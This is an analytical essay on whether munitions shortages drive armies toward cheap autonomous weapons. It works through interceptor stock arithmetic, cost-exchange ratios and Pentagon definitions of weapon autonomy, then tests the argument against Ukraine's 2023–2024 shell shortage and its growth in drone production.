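# Do munitions shortages speed the adoption of cheap autonomous weapons?

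## How a munitions shortage could lead to cheap autonomous weapons

Munitions are the weapons that fighting uses up, such as shells, bombs, missiles, and the interceptors that air defence crews fire at incoming missiles, aircraft and drones. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, several armed forces have fired expensive munitions faster than factories could replace them. This happened first in Ukraine, then in the Red Sea, where the US Navy shot down missiles and drones that Yemen's Houthi movement launched at shipping, and again in 2026, when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Over the same years, cheap drones became common weapons. *Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) puts the production capacity of Ukraine, the world's 57th largest economy, at four million drones a year. A few newer models can follow or even find a target with no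 pilot at the controls.

The argument that a munitions shortage leads to cheap autonomous weapons combines two claims. The first is about substitution, which means buying or using a cheaper weapon for a job that a scarce weapon did, as when an army short of missiles buys drones. The second is about delegation, which means moving the selection or engagement of targets from a person to a machine, as when an army with more drones than pilots lets software take over. People readily combine the two, but evidence for substitution is not evidence for delegation, because either can happen without the other. A country can fill its depots with cheap drones that people fly by hand, and some of the oldest weapons that pick their own targets are very expensive.

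### How fast a stock runs out

An armed force has a munitions shortage when its stock is too small for planned needs or when it uses weapons faster than industry replaces them. To judge a stock, a planner needs to know its size, how many weapons crews fire each day, how many the factory delivers each day, and the lead time, which is the wait between an order and its first delivery.

Suppose a country has 1,000 interceptors, fires 20 a day and produces 2 a day. Its stock shrinks by 18 a day and runs out after about 56 days. If firing then stops, the country needs 500 days to rebuild the stock. In general, a stock of S interceptors lasts S / (u − p) days, where u is daily use and p is daily production, and takes S / p days to rebuild once firing stops.

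Two a day is a realistic production rate for an advanced interceptor. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) report in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, or 1.6 a day, and wants to reach 2,000 a year by 2027.

The same formula gives the effect of each remedy on the invented country's endurance:

| Change to the example | Days until the stock runs out |
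|---|---|
| No change | 56 |
| The factory doubles its output to 4 a day | 63 |
| The country starts the war with 2,000 interceptors | 111 |
| A cheaper weapon takes over half of the shots | 125 |
| A cheaper weapon takes over three-quarters of the shots | 333 |
| A cheaper weapon takes over nine-tenths of the shots | It never runs out |

Doubling production lets the country fight for one more week and halves the time it needs to recover afterwards. It gains that week only if the extra interceptors start arriving on the first day. If the lead time is two years, interceptors ordered on the first day start arriving about 22 months after the launchers are empty. A larger stock helps a lot, but the country has to buy it before the war. Once the war starts, the firing rate is the only one of these numbers that a commander can change quickly, and lowering it without leaving targets undefended means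 firing a different weapon. The arithmetic behind this simple argument for substitution is hard to fault.

The definition also allows a shortage in peacetime. If the invented country's planners expect a 90-day war at the same rates, they need 90 times 18, or 1,620 interceptors, which is 620 more than the 1,000 in the depots. If they then decide that the enemy is stronger than they thought and crews will fire 30 a day, the need rises to 2,520, though the stock has not changed. Because this kind of shortage comes from a forecast, it can be hard to distinguish from fear of a large opponent.

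### What the cost-exchange ratio leaves out

Much of the public argument about drones concerns the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side spends on a weapon divided by what the other side spends on the thing it destroys or stops. By Horowitz and Kahn's figures, an advanced Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million and the drone it shoots down about $35,000, a ratio of about 114 to 1 against the defender. The Coyote interceptor costs much less, at $125,000 a shot, but the defender still spends 3.6 times as much as the attacker.

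One-way attack drones can cost an attacker much less than missiles even when most of the drones are shot down. If defenders shoot down 80 percent of them, which Horowitz and Kahn give as about the best that defenders often managed in Ukraine, the attacker has to launch five on average to get one through. Five drones at $35,000 each cost $175,000. A single American air-to-surface standoff missile, fired from beyond the reach of the target's defences, costs up to $2 million, according to Horowitz and Schwartz. This comparison somewhat overstates the drones' advantage because they lack the countermeasures of a sophisticated cruise missile, but the cost difference is large enough that some correction would not eliminate it.

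The 114-to-1 cost ratio is a poor guide to whether a crew should fire, though, because it leaves out the value of whatever the drone was about to hit. Suppose a drone has an even chance of destroying a radar worth $300 million. The expected loss is $150 million, so a $4 million interceptor that reliably prevents it saves more than $37 for every dollar spent. At the same odds, firing is worth the cost whenever the target is worth more than $8 million. Drones that got through in the Iran war did damage on that scale and worse. Horowitz and Kahn report that a single drone attack killed six US service members and that drones destroyed several radar systems.

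An interceptor's price can also make firing look like a better choice than it is. Suppose the crew has one interceptor left and expects a ballistic missile tomorrow that would do $500 million of damage. Firing at today's drone would save the $150 million but lose the $500 million. The interceptor cost $4 million, but its value to the crew is now the damage it could prevent later, and that value rises as the stock shrinks. A defender in this position wants a cheap interceptor mainly to conserve the better ones.

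A poor cost ratio and a munitions shortage are separate pressures, and either can exist without the other. Artillery shells can be scarce even though they are cheap, and a defender can have plenty of interceptors that cost more than the drones they destroy. A ministry that buys cheap drones because its existing way of fighting costs too much is responding to its budget, even if its spokesman also mentions empty depots.

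### Who picks the target

The Pentagon classifies weapons by the role a person plays in choosing what to attack. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention". This includes operator-supervised weapons, which an operator can watch and stop during an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons to the more familiar phrases human "out of the loop", "on the loop" and "in the loop".

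Three small drones that look alike from the ground can have very different degrees of autonomy. The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone sees through its camera, finds a vehicle and steers into it. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand, so this drone may fall outside it, although Human Rights Watch (2023) considers remotely operated armed drones semi-autonomous under the directive. With terminal guidance, the pilot still picks the vehicle, but software steers the last part of the flight and can continue if the radio link fails. Under the directive, terminal guidance leaves a weapon semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which target to select. The third drone flies to an area, searches it and attacks whatever matches its instructions. It is an autonomous weapon because no person picks the particular vehicle it destroys.

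| Weapon | What the person does | What the machine does | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone under manual control | Finds the target and steers into it | Obeys the controls | Outside the directive, or semi-autonomous |
| FPV drone with terminal guidance | Finds and picks the target | Steers the final approach | Semi-autonomous |
| Long-range attack drone sent to fixed coordinates | Picks the place | Navigates there | Semi-autonomous |
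| Patriot battery in automatic mode | Switches it on, watches, can stop it | Detects, picks and fires | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Harpy, an Israeli drone of the early 1990s that hunts radars | Launches it towards an area | Detects, picks and attacks | Arguably autonomous |

The hard cases depend on what counts as a "specific target group". The directive's examples are a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and it excludes a general class, such as one model of tank. A drone sent against the column on the north road is therefore semi-autonomous, but a drone with identical software is autonomous if it is sent against any tank of that model in the valley. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis from July 2026, describes a case in between. A brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that its scouts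 saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones now hunt for single tanks that probably belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether a person has still selected the targets.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous also depends on how it is operated. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise targets, track them and coordinate with other drones. The company has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said an operator must approve each attack. Used that way, the Altius is semi-autonomous, even though it is capable of autonomy. This makes autonomous weapons hard to count, because their classification may depend on a setting or an order that outsiders cannot see.

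Definitions of autonomy also vary in how much they require. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concludes that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a single drone, meaning a machine that takes a goal, plans its route, finds the target and chooses how to strike. It names Russia's V2U drone as the closest. The Pentagon's definition requires much less, and weapons met it decades ago. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (October 2026), Horowitz and his co-author cite the Patriot and the US Navy's automatic ship guns, which have been in service since the 1980s and can detect and fire at incoming threats faster than any human. They would rather ask how autonomous a weapon is than whether it is autonomous. That is sensible for describing a weapon, but the yes-or-no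 question of whether the machine selects the target is more useful for tracing a cause, because it distinguishes complete delegation from partial steps such as terminal guidance.

US policy bans none of these categories. The directive requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to the Congressional Research Service, this means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why a weapon is used, but doesn't require manual control. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls it a myth that the policy requires a human in the loop. A shortage could therefore push the United States towards autonomous weapons without a ban having to be repealed first, although most new ones need approval from senior officials.

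### From scarce weapons to cheap ones

The best-known case for cheap weapons comes from Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024. He uses the term "precise mass" for the shift to large numbers of cheap, accurate, increasingly autonomous weapons. Horowitz and Schwartz argue that accuracy used to be expensive. A country needed satellites and reconnaissance aircraft to find targets, bombers or submarines to carry the weapons, guided munitions, and people trained to make it all work together. The United States paid for the whole system and accepted a smaller force in exchange. In their data on eight technologies, from ballistic missiles to satellites, the United States has been well ahead of every other country since at least the late 1980s, and their statistical analysis suggests that this lead discouraged some rivals from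 trying to match it.

Then the inputs for accurate weapons became cheap. Better manufacturing, commercial satellites, common knowledge of how guidance works, and progress in autonomy and AI made accurate strikes possible for Iran and for the Houthis, who build their own versions of Iranian drones. Armies no longer had to choose between having many weapons and having accurate ones. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz says the fighting in Ukraine, the Red Sea and the Middle East definitively shows a change in the character of war.

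Horowitz and Schwartz treat scarcity as a secondary reason for adopting cheap autonomous weapons. They mention the long lead times of sophisticated weapons and count how quickly factories can make cheap drones as a major advantage. But they reject the idea that precise mass is a stopgap until American industry recovers. They point out that even a rich country can afford only so many missiles at $2 million each, and they expect cheap weapons to complement expensive ones more than replace them. That expectation weakens the simple argument that shortages speed adoption. If drones wear down an enemy's defences so that a stealthy missile can get through, an army that runs out of those missiles has less use for drones in that job.

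Sceptics dispute how much drones have changed war. *High Tech Hype and the Reality of Unmanned Systems* (Mandle, 2026), written for the US Army War College, describes small drones as an evolution within a longer information revolution. Mandle argues that they have not decided a war, that countermeasures such as jammers, lasers and interceptor drones are making them less effective, and that they still depend on people, who are in short supply in both Russia and Ukraine. He cites reports that most FPV strikes on armoured vehicles hit ones that mines or anti-tank missiles had already stopped, and that FPVs account for only 10 to 15 percent of the vehicles destroyed. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues more broadly that Western countries have put too much faith in replacing large numbers of troops with machines, more because of their culture than because war demands it.

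Mandle's battlefield evidence runs only to about the end of 2024, and later figures fit his argument less well. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, cites reports that FPV drones caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses, and CSIS estimates that drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. But Mandle's main objection is about who wins wars, and these figures don't measure that, since a weapon can carry out most of the strikes in a stalemate.

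Even if the sceptics are right about all of this, shortages could still speed the adoption of drones, because armies under pressure adopt weapons that are merely good enough. Mandle describes armed drones as a form of indirect fire (fire at targets the crew cannot see, as with artillery) that reduces cost and eases supply, which comes close to calling them a substitute for artillery. If he is right, an army should lose some of its interest in drones when shells become plentiful again. If Horowitz is right, drone use should keep growing even when the depots are full. Their disagreement about revolutions therefore yields predictions that can be checked against the cases.

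### From cheap weapons to ones that pick targets

The reasons for the second step are weaker than they look, because cheap weapons do not have to be autonomous. An Iranian Shahed-136 flies up to 2,000 kilometres to a point that a person chose before launch. A country could replace all its cruise missiles with drones like that without delegating any more decisions to machines.

Replacing missiles with small drones can increase human control. The Javelin, the shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that the United States sent to Ukraine, guides itself to the target after the soldier fires, so the directive would class it as semi-autonomous. An FPV drone needs a pilot all the way to impact. When an infantry unit runs out of Javelins and switches to hand-flown drones, a person takes over the guidance that the missile did automatically. When the unit later adds terminal guidance to its drones, it regains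 some of the automation that the more expensive missile already had.

A munitions shortage could encourage autonomy because replacing missiles with cheap drones takes more people. Davis calculates that the price of one Javelin buys more than 130 FPV drones, so even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the same money brings 13 times the effect. This calculation leaves out labour, since each success at that rate takes ten flights' worth of a pilot's time, and the pilot is only part of the crew. CSIS describes a typical strike mission with a pilot for each drone, an operator watching the sensor feeds, an engineer preparing the payload and a commander who decides on the attack, so one FPV drone hitting a target takes three to six people. An army short of both missiles and people therefore has a reason to let software do some of the crew's work. Mandle, though sceptical, reaches nearly the same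 conclusion. He writes that drones will not replace soldiers unless militaries adopt full autonomy, and that a shift towards it could offset the expense of costlier, limited munitions.

### Other causes that could produce the same result

Armies might have bought cheap drones, and put software in control of some of them, even without a munitions shortage. The most general reason is that component prices have fallen. Davis calculates that a satellite-navigation receiver now costs 0.13 percent of what it did in 1980 and weighs 0.029 percent as much. He links this to Jevons's paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. When something becomes cheaper to use, people find new uses for it and total demand rises. On that view, the number of drones would have grown rapidly anyway, and the war in Ukraine mostly affected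 where that happened first.

Armies also adopt cheap autonomous weapons by copying an enemy. The American LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that US forces first used in combat in the opening strikes on Iran, was reverse-engineered from Iran's Shahed-136. Mandle argues that Russia built up its own drone arsenal after seeing what Ukraine did with drones. An army can copy a weapon because it works, or because it does not want to be the only side without it, even if it has no shortage of munitions.

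Fear of China's numbers also pushes the United States in particular toward cheap autonomous weapons. *The Navy Needs Precise Mass and Here Is How to Get There* (Horowitz 2026) starts from deterrence in the Indo-Pacific, where the opponent would be a country with enormous manufacturing capacity. This cause is the hardest to separate from a shortage because, as in the 90-day example, a planner who raises the estimate of the enemy's strength creates a shortage on paper. It seems fairest to attribute adoption to a shortage only where firing or a supply failure drained the stock, and to fear of China where only the forecast changed.

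A government may also buy drones because it wants domestic factories that can make them, whether or not it is short of missiles. A second brief from the Congressional Research Service (2026) cites a Pentagon announcement about increasing the production of low-cost drones in the United States. Mandle suspects commercial interest as well, since companies selling experimental weapons benefit from talk of a revolution.

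Those four causes mainly affect substitution, while jamming and a lack of pilots affect delegation. According to CSIS, most drones depend on a continuous radio link to an operator, and most of them crash or drift off course when electronic warfare, terrain or distance cuts it. Software that can finish the attack alone solves this problem, which exists whether or not an army has run out of missiles. It also helps an army that cannot recruit or train enough pilots, which can happen even when missiles are plentiful.

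Jamming and pilot shortages are hard to separate from a munitions shortage as explanations for autonomy, because a munitions shortage might lie behind both. If an army adopts radio-controlled drones because it has no shells, its enemy will build jammers and its pilots will be overworked. Both will push the army towards autonomy, so the munitions shortage would be an indirect cause. If the army would have had just as many drones anyway, because they were cheap or because the enemy had them, the jamming would have come regardless and the munitions shortage would not explain the move to autonomy. How much a munitions shortage contributes to autonomy therefore depends on how much of the switch from shells to drones it caused.

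### Five tests

No government has run an experiment on this, so the evidence comes from comparing cases. Five questions help to separate a shortage from its rivals:

1. Did adoption start before the shortage?
2. Was it strongest where the shortage was worst?
3. Did it fall when supply recovered?
4. What reasons did officials give?
5. Did militaries without a shortage adopt too?

Each case should be judged both on whether the shortage led to cheap weapons and on whether those weapons select their own targets, because a shortage can lead to cheap weapons whose targets people still select.

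If adoption began before the shortage, the shortage did not start it but could still have sped it up. The test is whether the pace changed after stocks ran down. Development time complicates the dates. LUCAS took 18 months to pass through the Pentagon's acquisition system, which was quick, so a weapon that appears two months into a shortage must have been started for another reason.

A correlation between the severity of shortages and the adoption of cheap autonomous weapons is stronger evidence that shortages speed adoption if it appears across units or months within one army than if it appears across countries. Poor countries tend to run short of missiles and also to prefer cheap weapons, and poverty would explain both.

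If drone use fell after shell supplies recovered, that would be strong evidence that the shortage had increased it. Continued drone use would be weaker evidence against this explanation, because a temporary shortage can permanently change which weapons an army uses. By the time shells are available again, the army has trained its pilots and paid for the factories, and its soldiers may have found that they prefer drones.

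Officials' stated reasons for buying cheap autonomous weapons are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to overrate. A general asking for money has an incentive to say the depots are empty, and a ministry with a poor recruiting record may prefer to talk about technology rather than its lack of recruits. Stated reasons are stronger evidence when they appear in documents from before the purchase, when they name the weapon that ran out, and when they go against the speaker's interest. Officials may also complain about the cost of munitions or about having too few, and only the second complaint describes a shortage.

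Militaries that adopted cheap autonomous weapons despite having plenty of munitions serve as the comparison group. This comparison is imperfect after 2022 because many countries drained their own stocks by giving weapons to Ukraine, and the rest could watch the war on video and copy what they saw. For autonomous weapons in general, the comparison group is large. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Horowitz says that about 40 militaries have deployed them since the early 1980s, long before the present shortages. Militaries therefore don't need a missile shortage to adopt autonomous weapons, but a shortage may have sped up the arrival of cheap ones, such as small drones with cameras and chips that an army can lose by the thousand.

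## Ukraine's shell shortage and the rise of small attack drones

Ukraine's shell shortage may explain only part of its army's shift to small attack drones. Drone production took off before the worst of the shortage and kept climbing after shell deliveries picked up. People who argue that scarcity produces cheap weapons still usually start with Ukraine, because its gunners ran short of shells in the winter of 2023 to 2024 and, within two years, small drones were by most accounts causing most of the deaths at the front.

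### How the shells ran short

During its counter-offensive in the summer of 2023, Ukraine fired more shells than Russia. RUSI, a defence think tank in London, put the rates at 7,000 a day for Ukraine and 5,000 for Russia, according to The Telegraph's *From scones to drones* (2024). A Ukrainian platoon commander told the Financial Times that winter that he remembered about 8,000 a day. By then the army had cut its fire to roughly a quarter of that, according to Mind.ua's *Due to lack of shells, Ukrainian Armed Forces cut artillery shelling*, a summary of the Financial Times story.

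By February 2024 Russia was firing far more shells than Ukraine. Ukraine's defence minister, Rustem Umerov, wrote to his EU counterparts that his troops were firing at most 2,000 155mm shells, the main NATO calibre, a day. *Ukraine trails Russia badly in shell fire rate, access to resupplies* (bne IntelliNews, 2024) puts that at less than a third of Russia's rate. Umerov's figure leaves out shells for Ukraine's Soviet-era guns, so the total was somewhat higher, but it was still low by the estimates of the time. A 2024 AFP report in the Kyiv Post said Ukraine needed 75,000 to 90,000 shells a month just to hold its lines, and 200,000 to 250,000 for a major offensive. At Umerov's rate, its 155mm guns were firing at most 60,000 a month.

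American and European supplies fell short at about the same time. Congress held up further US aid from October 2023 until April 2024. The United States had sent cluster shells in 2023, partly because it had too few ordinary ones to give. European governments had already given away much of their stocks, and the EU missed its target of a million rounds, as Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's artillery deficit twice as severe* (2024) reported. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine Solved Its Artillery Problem*, calls the gap in firepower the main reason Ukraine's army could not hold in the east, where it gave up the town of Avdiivka.

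The shortage began a few months before Ukraine's gunners had to slow their fire, though. At 7,000 rounds a day, Ukraine was using about 210,000 a month. Davis puts total American output of 155mm shells, as late as 2025, at 50,000 a month. Ukraine could keep up its summer rate only by depleting its allies' stockpiles, so it was already short of munitions.

Supply has since improved, though people disagree about how much. Armin Papperger, head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, said in November 2026 that Ukraine uses 1 million to 1.3 million shells a year and makes more than half of them itself (Militarnyi, *Domestic Production Supplies Over 50% of Ukraine’s Artillery Shells*, 2026). That is about 2,700 to 3,600 a day. Most of the rest come through a Czech-led purchasing scheme, which the Czech president credits with over 60 percent of the artillery ammunition Ukraine receives. The number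 of countries paying for the scheme fell from 18 to nine by May 2026, but a Czech spokesman said total funding held up (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Receives Over 60% of Its Artillery Ammunition*, 2026).

Ukraine now seems to have enough shells for defence, but too few for a large attack and too few long-range ones. Axe's conclusion that Ukraine has solved its shell problem may therefore be right, and so may an artillery major in the Azov Brigade who told Militarnyi in August that there was an acute shortage. Papperger's figure roughly matches what AFP's source thought a defending army needed, 900,000 to 1.1 million shells a year, but it is at most half the summer 2023 rate. The major also wanted half of his shells to reach beyond 30 kilometres, and a good part of Ukraine's own production has a shorter range.

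### How many drones

Ukraine had almost no attack-drone industry when the full-scale invasion began. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre, counts seven companies making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. The later totals in this table come from Ukrainian officials, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*. The FPV delivery figures come from Denys Shmyhal, then defence minister, quoted in Hubina's *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025* (2025). He gave the 2025 number and said it was almost two and a half times the 2024 number.

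| Year | Drones of all types made | FPV drones delivered to the army | Ukrainian shells fired per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | About 5,000 | No figure | No figure |
| 2023 | 800,000 | No figure | 7,000 in summer |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | About 1.2 million | 2,000 at most in February (155mm only) |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | 3 million | No figure |
| 2026 | 7 million planned | No figure | 2,700 to 3,600 |

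Officials and researchers often mix up production, deliveries and capacity, so their figures don't agree well. Molloy gives 4.5 million FPV drones for 2025, but OSW (2025), a research institute in Warsaw, expected about 4.5 million drones of all types that year, only about 2 million of them FPVs. Molloy also describes the growth from 5,000 to 4.5 million as 900 percent, but it is 900-fold. Her estimate that the army used about 10,000 drones a month in 2024 is hard to reconcile with Shmyhal's figures, which imply that ten times as many were delivered.

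The numbers for 2026 vary even more, though no one disputes that production is rising. In January, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPVs a year. In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed for 20 million, according to *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). He may have meant what the factories could make with enough money.

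### What drones took over, and what they did not

During the shortage, observers were already describing the drones as a replacement for shells, including Euromaidan Press in February 2024. An article that Low (2024) reposted in March called them an effective stopgap, though it compared a two-pound drone that flies two miles with a hundred-pound shell that flies 15. ISW, an American institute that tracks the war daily, judged in its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, April 10, 2024* (2024) that FPVs had made up for part of the shell shortage but could not make up for all of it. The assessment also cites Zelensky, who had just told the German newspaper BILD that drones cannot replace artillery, air defence systems or long-range missiles. He was asking Congress for shells at the time and had a strong reason to play the drones down, but few people who have studied the fighting contradict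 him.

Drones replaced shells best when the target was one vehicle or a few soldiers within their range. Official figures allow a rough estimate of their success rate. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025. The army received about 3 million FPVs that year, which works out to 27 strikes for every 100 drones, or nearly four drones per hit. The real rate for FPVs is probably lower, because the count includes strikes by bomber drones, which can be reused. However, some of the 3 million FPVs may still have been in storage at the end of the year, which would raise the rate.

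The Azov major's rule is that a howitzer needs 8 to 12 shells to destroy a target. A drone hit doesn't always destroy its target, so four drones are not equivalent to ten shells. But an army with plenty of drones and few shells can clearly still destroy many targets.

FPVs have also taken over some of artillery's role against attackers in the open. In Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026), Valentyn Bohdanov, a Ukrainian tank platoon commander, says that tanks no longer enter open fields because FPVs would pepper them. His own tank spends its days under netting.

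Drones replace shells less easily when gunners need to suppress an enemy, which means landing enough shells around him to keep him from shooting or moving, whether or not they hit him. The major says this takes five or six shells per target, and that his crews now settle for suppression because they lack the shells to destroy targets. One FPV threatens only whoever its pilot is looking at, and it is gone once it explodes. A commander would need many pilots flying at once, each with a free radio channel, to suppress a whole trench line for ten minutes while infantry cross a field.

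Drones are also weaker in bad weather. A pilot can't steer into a target hidden by fog, whereas a gun crew with coordinates can still fire. Davis counts poor weather among the things that will keep cheap sensors from ever making the battlefield transparent. Fog also makes it harder for artillery to find new targets, since tactical drones supply 86 percent of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders get, according to Molloy.

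The field research mostly treats drones as working alongside artillery. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* concludes that drones have complemented artillery, tanks and infantry and replaced none of them. Molloy calls FPVs a central pillar of the war effort, "especially as artillery ammunition shortages have at times limited Ukraine's firepower". Her evidence is 38 anonymous interviews of up to an hour each, with Ukrainian soldiers and drone makers and with Australian officials and specialists. Such interviews are useful for learning how crews use drones, but less so for measuring how much a shortage mattered, since people who fly or build drones for a living are likely to think well of them.

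RUSI's work in Ukraine has a similar limit. Watling and Reynolds based *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* on visits to five brigades and several assault units on the Donetsk and Sumy fronts in November 2024 and January 2025. They describe it as field notes, not an academic study.

### Who counted the casualties

Many accounts put drones' share at 80 percent, but they don't always measure the same thing. The ministry claimed in January 2026 that drones accounted for 80 percent of the Russian targets that Ukrainian forces destroyed or damaged in 2025. Molloy applies the figure to battlefield casualties and gives 60 to 70 percent for damaged and destroyed equipment. The Kyiv Independent applies it to all battlefield casualties, which would include Ukrainians. The CSIS estimate of roughly 80 percent, from a different paper, was about strike missions. Ukraine's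 Security Council credits FPVs alone with 60 percent of Russian losses but does not explain its method.

*Ukraine’s drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (Ukraine’s Ministry of Defence, 2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russians between January and 25 October 2026. This count is better supported than most wartime claims because troops upload video of each strike to DELTA, the army's battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government defence technology programme, check it.

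There are still reasons to be cautious about these counts, because the government that produces them wants the results to look good. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment, so they have a motive to film everything. Reviewers also cannot always tell from a few seconds of video whether a soldier was wounded or whether another drone had already hit him.

A larger problem is that 302,000 is a count, and calculating the drones' share of casualties also requires knowing how many Russians all other weapons killed or wounded. Because shells carry no cameras, artillery casualties are harder to record than drone casualties, so the drones' share probably looks bigger than it is.

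Even if measured perfectly, drones' share of casualties would be poor evidence of how good they are, because it also rises when artillery fires less. Suppose shells cause 70 casualties a day and drones cause 30. If the army then has to cut its shelling by three-quarters, and casualties from shells fall in proportion, shells cause 17.5 a day. The drones' share rises from 30 to 63 percent, although they still cause 30 casualties a day. Some of the rise in drones' share in 2024 must have come from reduced shelling.

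The monthly totals for 2026 can be compared with one another because the same people counted them by the same method. According to *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026), verified hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October. Casualties rose much less, from 29,572 to about 34,500 if the last six days of October ran at the pace of the first 25. Hits per casualty therefore rose from 3.6 to 7.5. Russian soldiers may have become harder to find, or pilots may have used more of their drones on equipment, buildings and other drones. The totals don't dip much in winter either, since January had more casualties a day than June, although a monthly average would hide the effect of a week of fog.

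### Would the drones have come anyway?

Ukraine's drone production was growing fast before its shell stocks ran out. Output rose from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 800,000 in 2023, and factories could hardly have made that jump in the last three months of 2023, after Congress had stopped the aid. These dates rule out the popular explanation that the army turned to drones because it had run out of shells. The shortage may still have contributed, because Ukraine already depended on its allies' stocks that summer, and planners who saw a shortfall coming had reason to order drones early.

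Drone output grew 2.75-fold in 2024, about doubled in 2025, and would grow 1.75-fold in 2026 under the ministry's April plan. This gradual slowdown is much as one would expect of any young industry. If the shell shortage had been the main cause, one would expect a burst of growth in 2024 that faded as shell supplies recovered. However, yearly totals could hide a burst in the spring of 2024, and factories short of parts or cash may have been unable to raise output even if the army urgently wanted more drones.

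Drone orders and deliveries have risen even as shell supplies have recovered. The defence ministry's purchasing agency ordered 5.5 times as many drones in 2026, up to early October, as in the same period of 2025, and received nearly 3.7 times as many, according to Powers (2026), in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*. The head of Ukrainian Armor, a manufacturer that would benefit from more orders, told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine’s shell factories outpace state orders, arms company chief says*, that Ukraine's shell factories could make more than the state buys. If he is right, money now limits the supply of at least some kinds of shell, and the government is putting much of its money into drones. That choice isn't entirely its own, because foreign donors pay for many of the drones and may prefer to fund them rather than shells.

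The reasons officials give have also changed. In early 2024 they cited a lack of shells. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then the top general, argued that Ukraine would have to rely on itself and on drones that year. By the end of 2025 Shmyhal was calling unmanned systems the top priority because of their growing role on the battlefield. In October 2026 Yevhen Khmara, by then the defence minister, cited combat effectiveness and lower risk to soldiers. Neither Shmyhal nor Khmara mentioned a lack of shells in these statements, even though the major's crews were still rationing theirs.

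The best test would compare Ukrainian brigades that had shells with brigades that did not over the same months, but neither Molloy nor Watling and Reynolds set out to do this. The nearest substitute is Russia, which had more than three times as many shells as Ukraine in early 2024 and adopted small drones anyway. Its deputy defence minister, Alexei Krivoruchko, said in July 2026 that drone deliveries to the army had more than doubled compared with 2025, according to Sputnik's *Supply of Drones to Russian Army More Than Doubled Compared to 2025* (2026). Sputnik is state media and Krivoruchko gave no total, but CSIS independently describes Russian drone units, called Rubicon, that share standard procedures and hunt Ukrainian drone crews.

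Russia is an imperfect comparison because it could copy what it saw Ukraine doing, and because its own fire has fallen far below its peak of 40,000 to 60,000 shells a day. Euromaidan Press attributes that drop to Ukrainian attacks on Russian guns and ammunition depots. Even so, Russia's army was much better supplied and also adopted FPV drones. The shortage probably led Ukraine to adopt them months rather than years sooner, and in larger numbers, but Ukraine would have adopted them anyway.

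All of this concerns the use of drones in place of shells. Pilots still steered the drones by hand during the shortage. Makers later added software to finish the attack, a change Molloy attributes to jamming.

### Why a temporary shortage can have permanent effects

A shortage can start a change that outlasts it if the change is expensive to begin and cheap to continue. In a hypothetical example, an army must spend $300 million to set up drone schools and factories, after which hitting a target costs $1,000 less with drones than with shells. If the army expects to attack 100,000 targets, drones would save it only $100 million, so it sticks with shells.

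Now suppose the shells run out, so the only alternative to a drone is no attack at all. If each target left alone does $10,000 more harm than the price of the drones needed to attack it, switching is worth $1 billion, and the army pays the $300 million to switch. When the shells come back, that money is already spent and drones still save $1,000 a target, so the army keeps them. Someone who looks only at the later years will see an army that has plenty of shells but prefers drones.

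Ukraine has made several investments of this kind. The army had no formal specialism for drone operators at the start, but according to Molloy it created several, along with drone companies inside its brigades. In February 2024, with the shell shortage near its worst, Zelensky set up a separate drone branch, now the Unmanned Systems Forces. A branch has officers whose careers depend on drones and a commander who argues for drone funding. More than 500 companies were making drones by 2025, up from seven. OSW notes that the industry lost over 2 billion hryvnias in the first year of the invasion, largely because of heavy initial investment. Firms that have paid for their factories will want to keep them running.

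Units now earn points for hits and spend them in an online marketplace, so those that hit more targets can get more equipment for further strikes. The marketplace had delivered more than 774,000 pieces of equipment by November 2026, according to Averre. Each filmed strike also adds to an archive of some five million labelled images, which developers use to train software that recognises targets.

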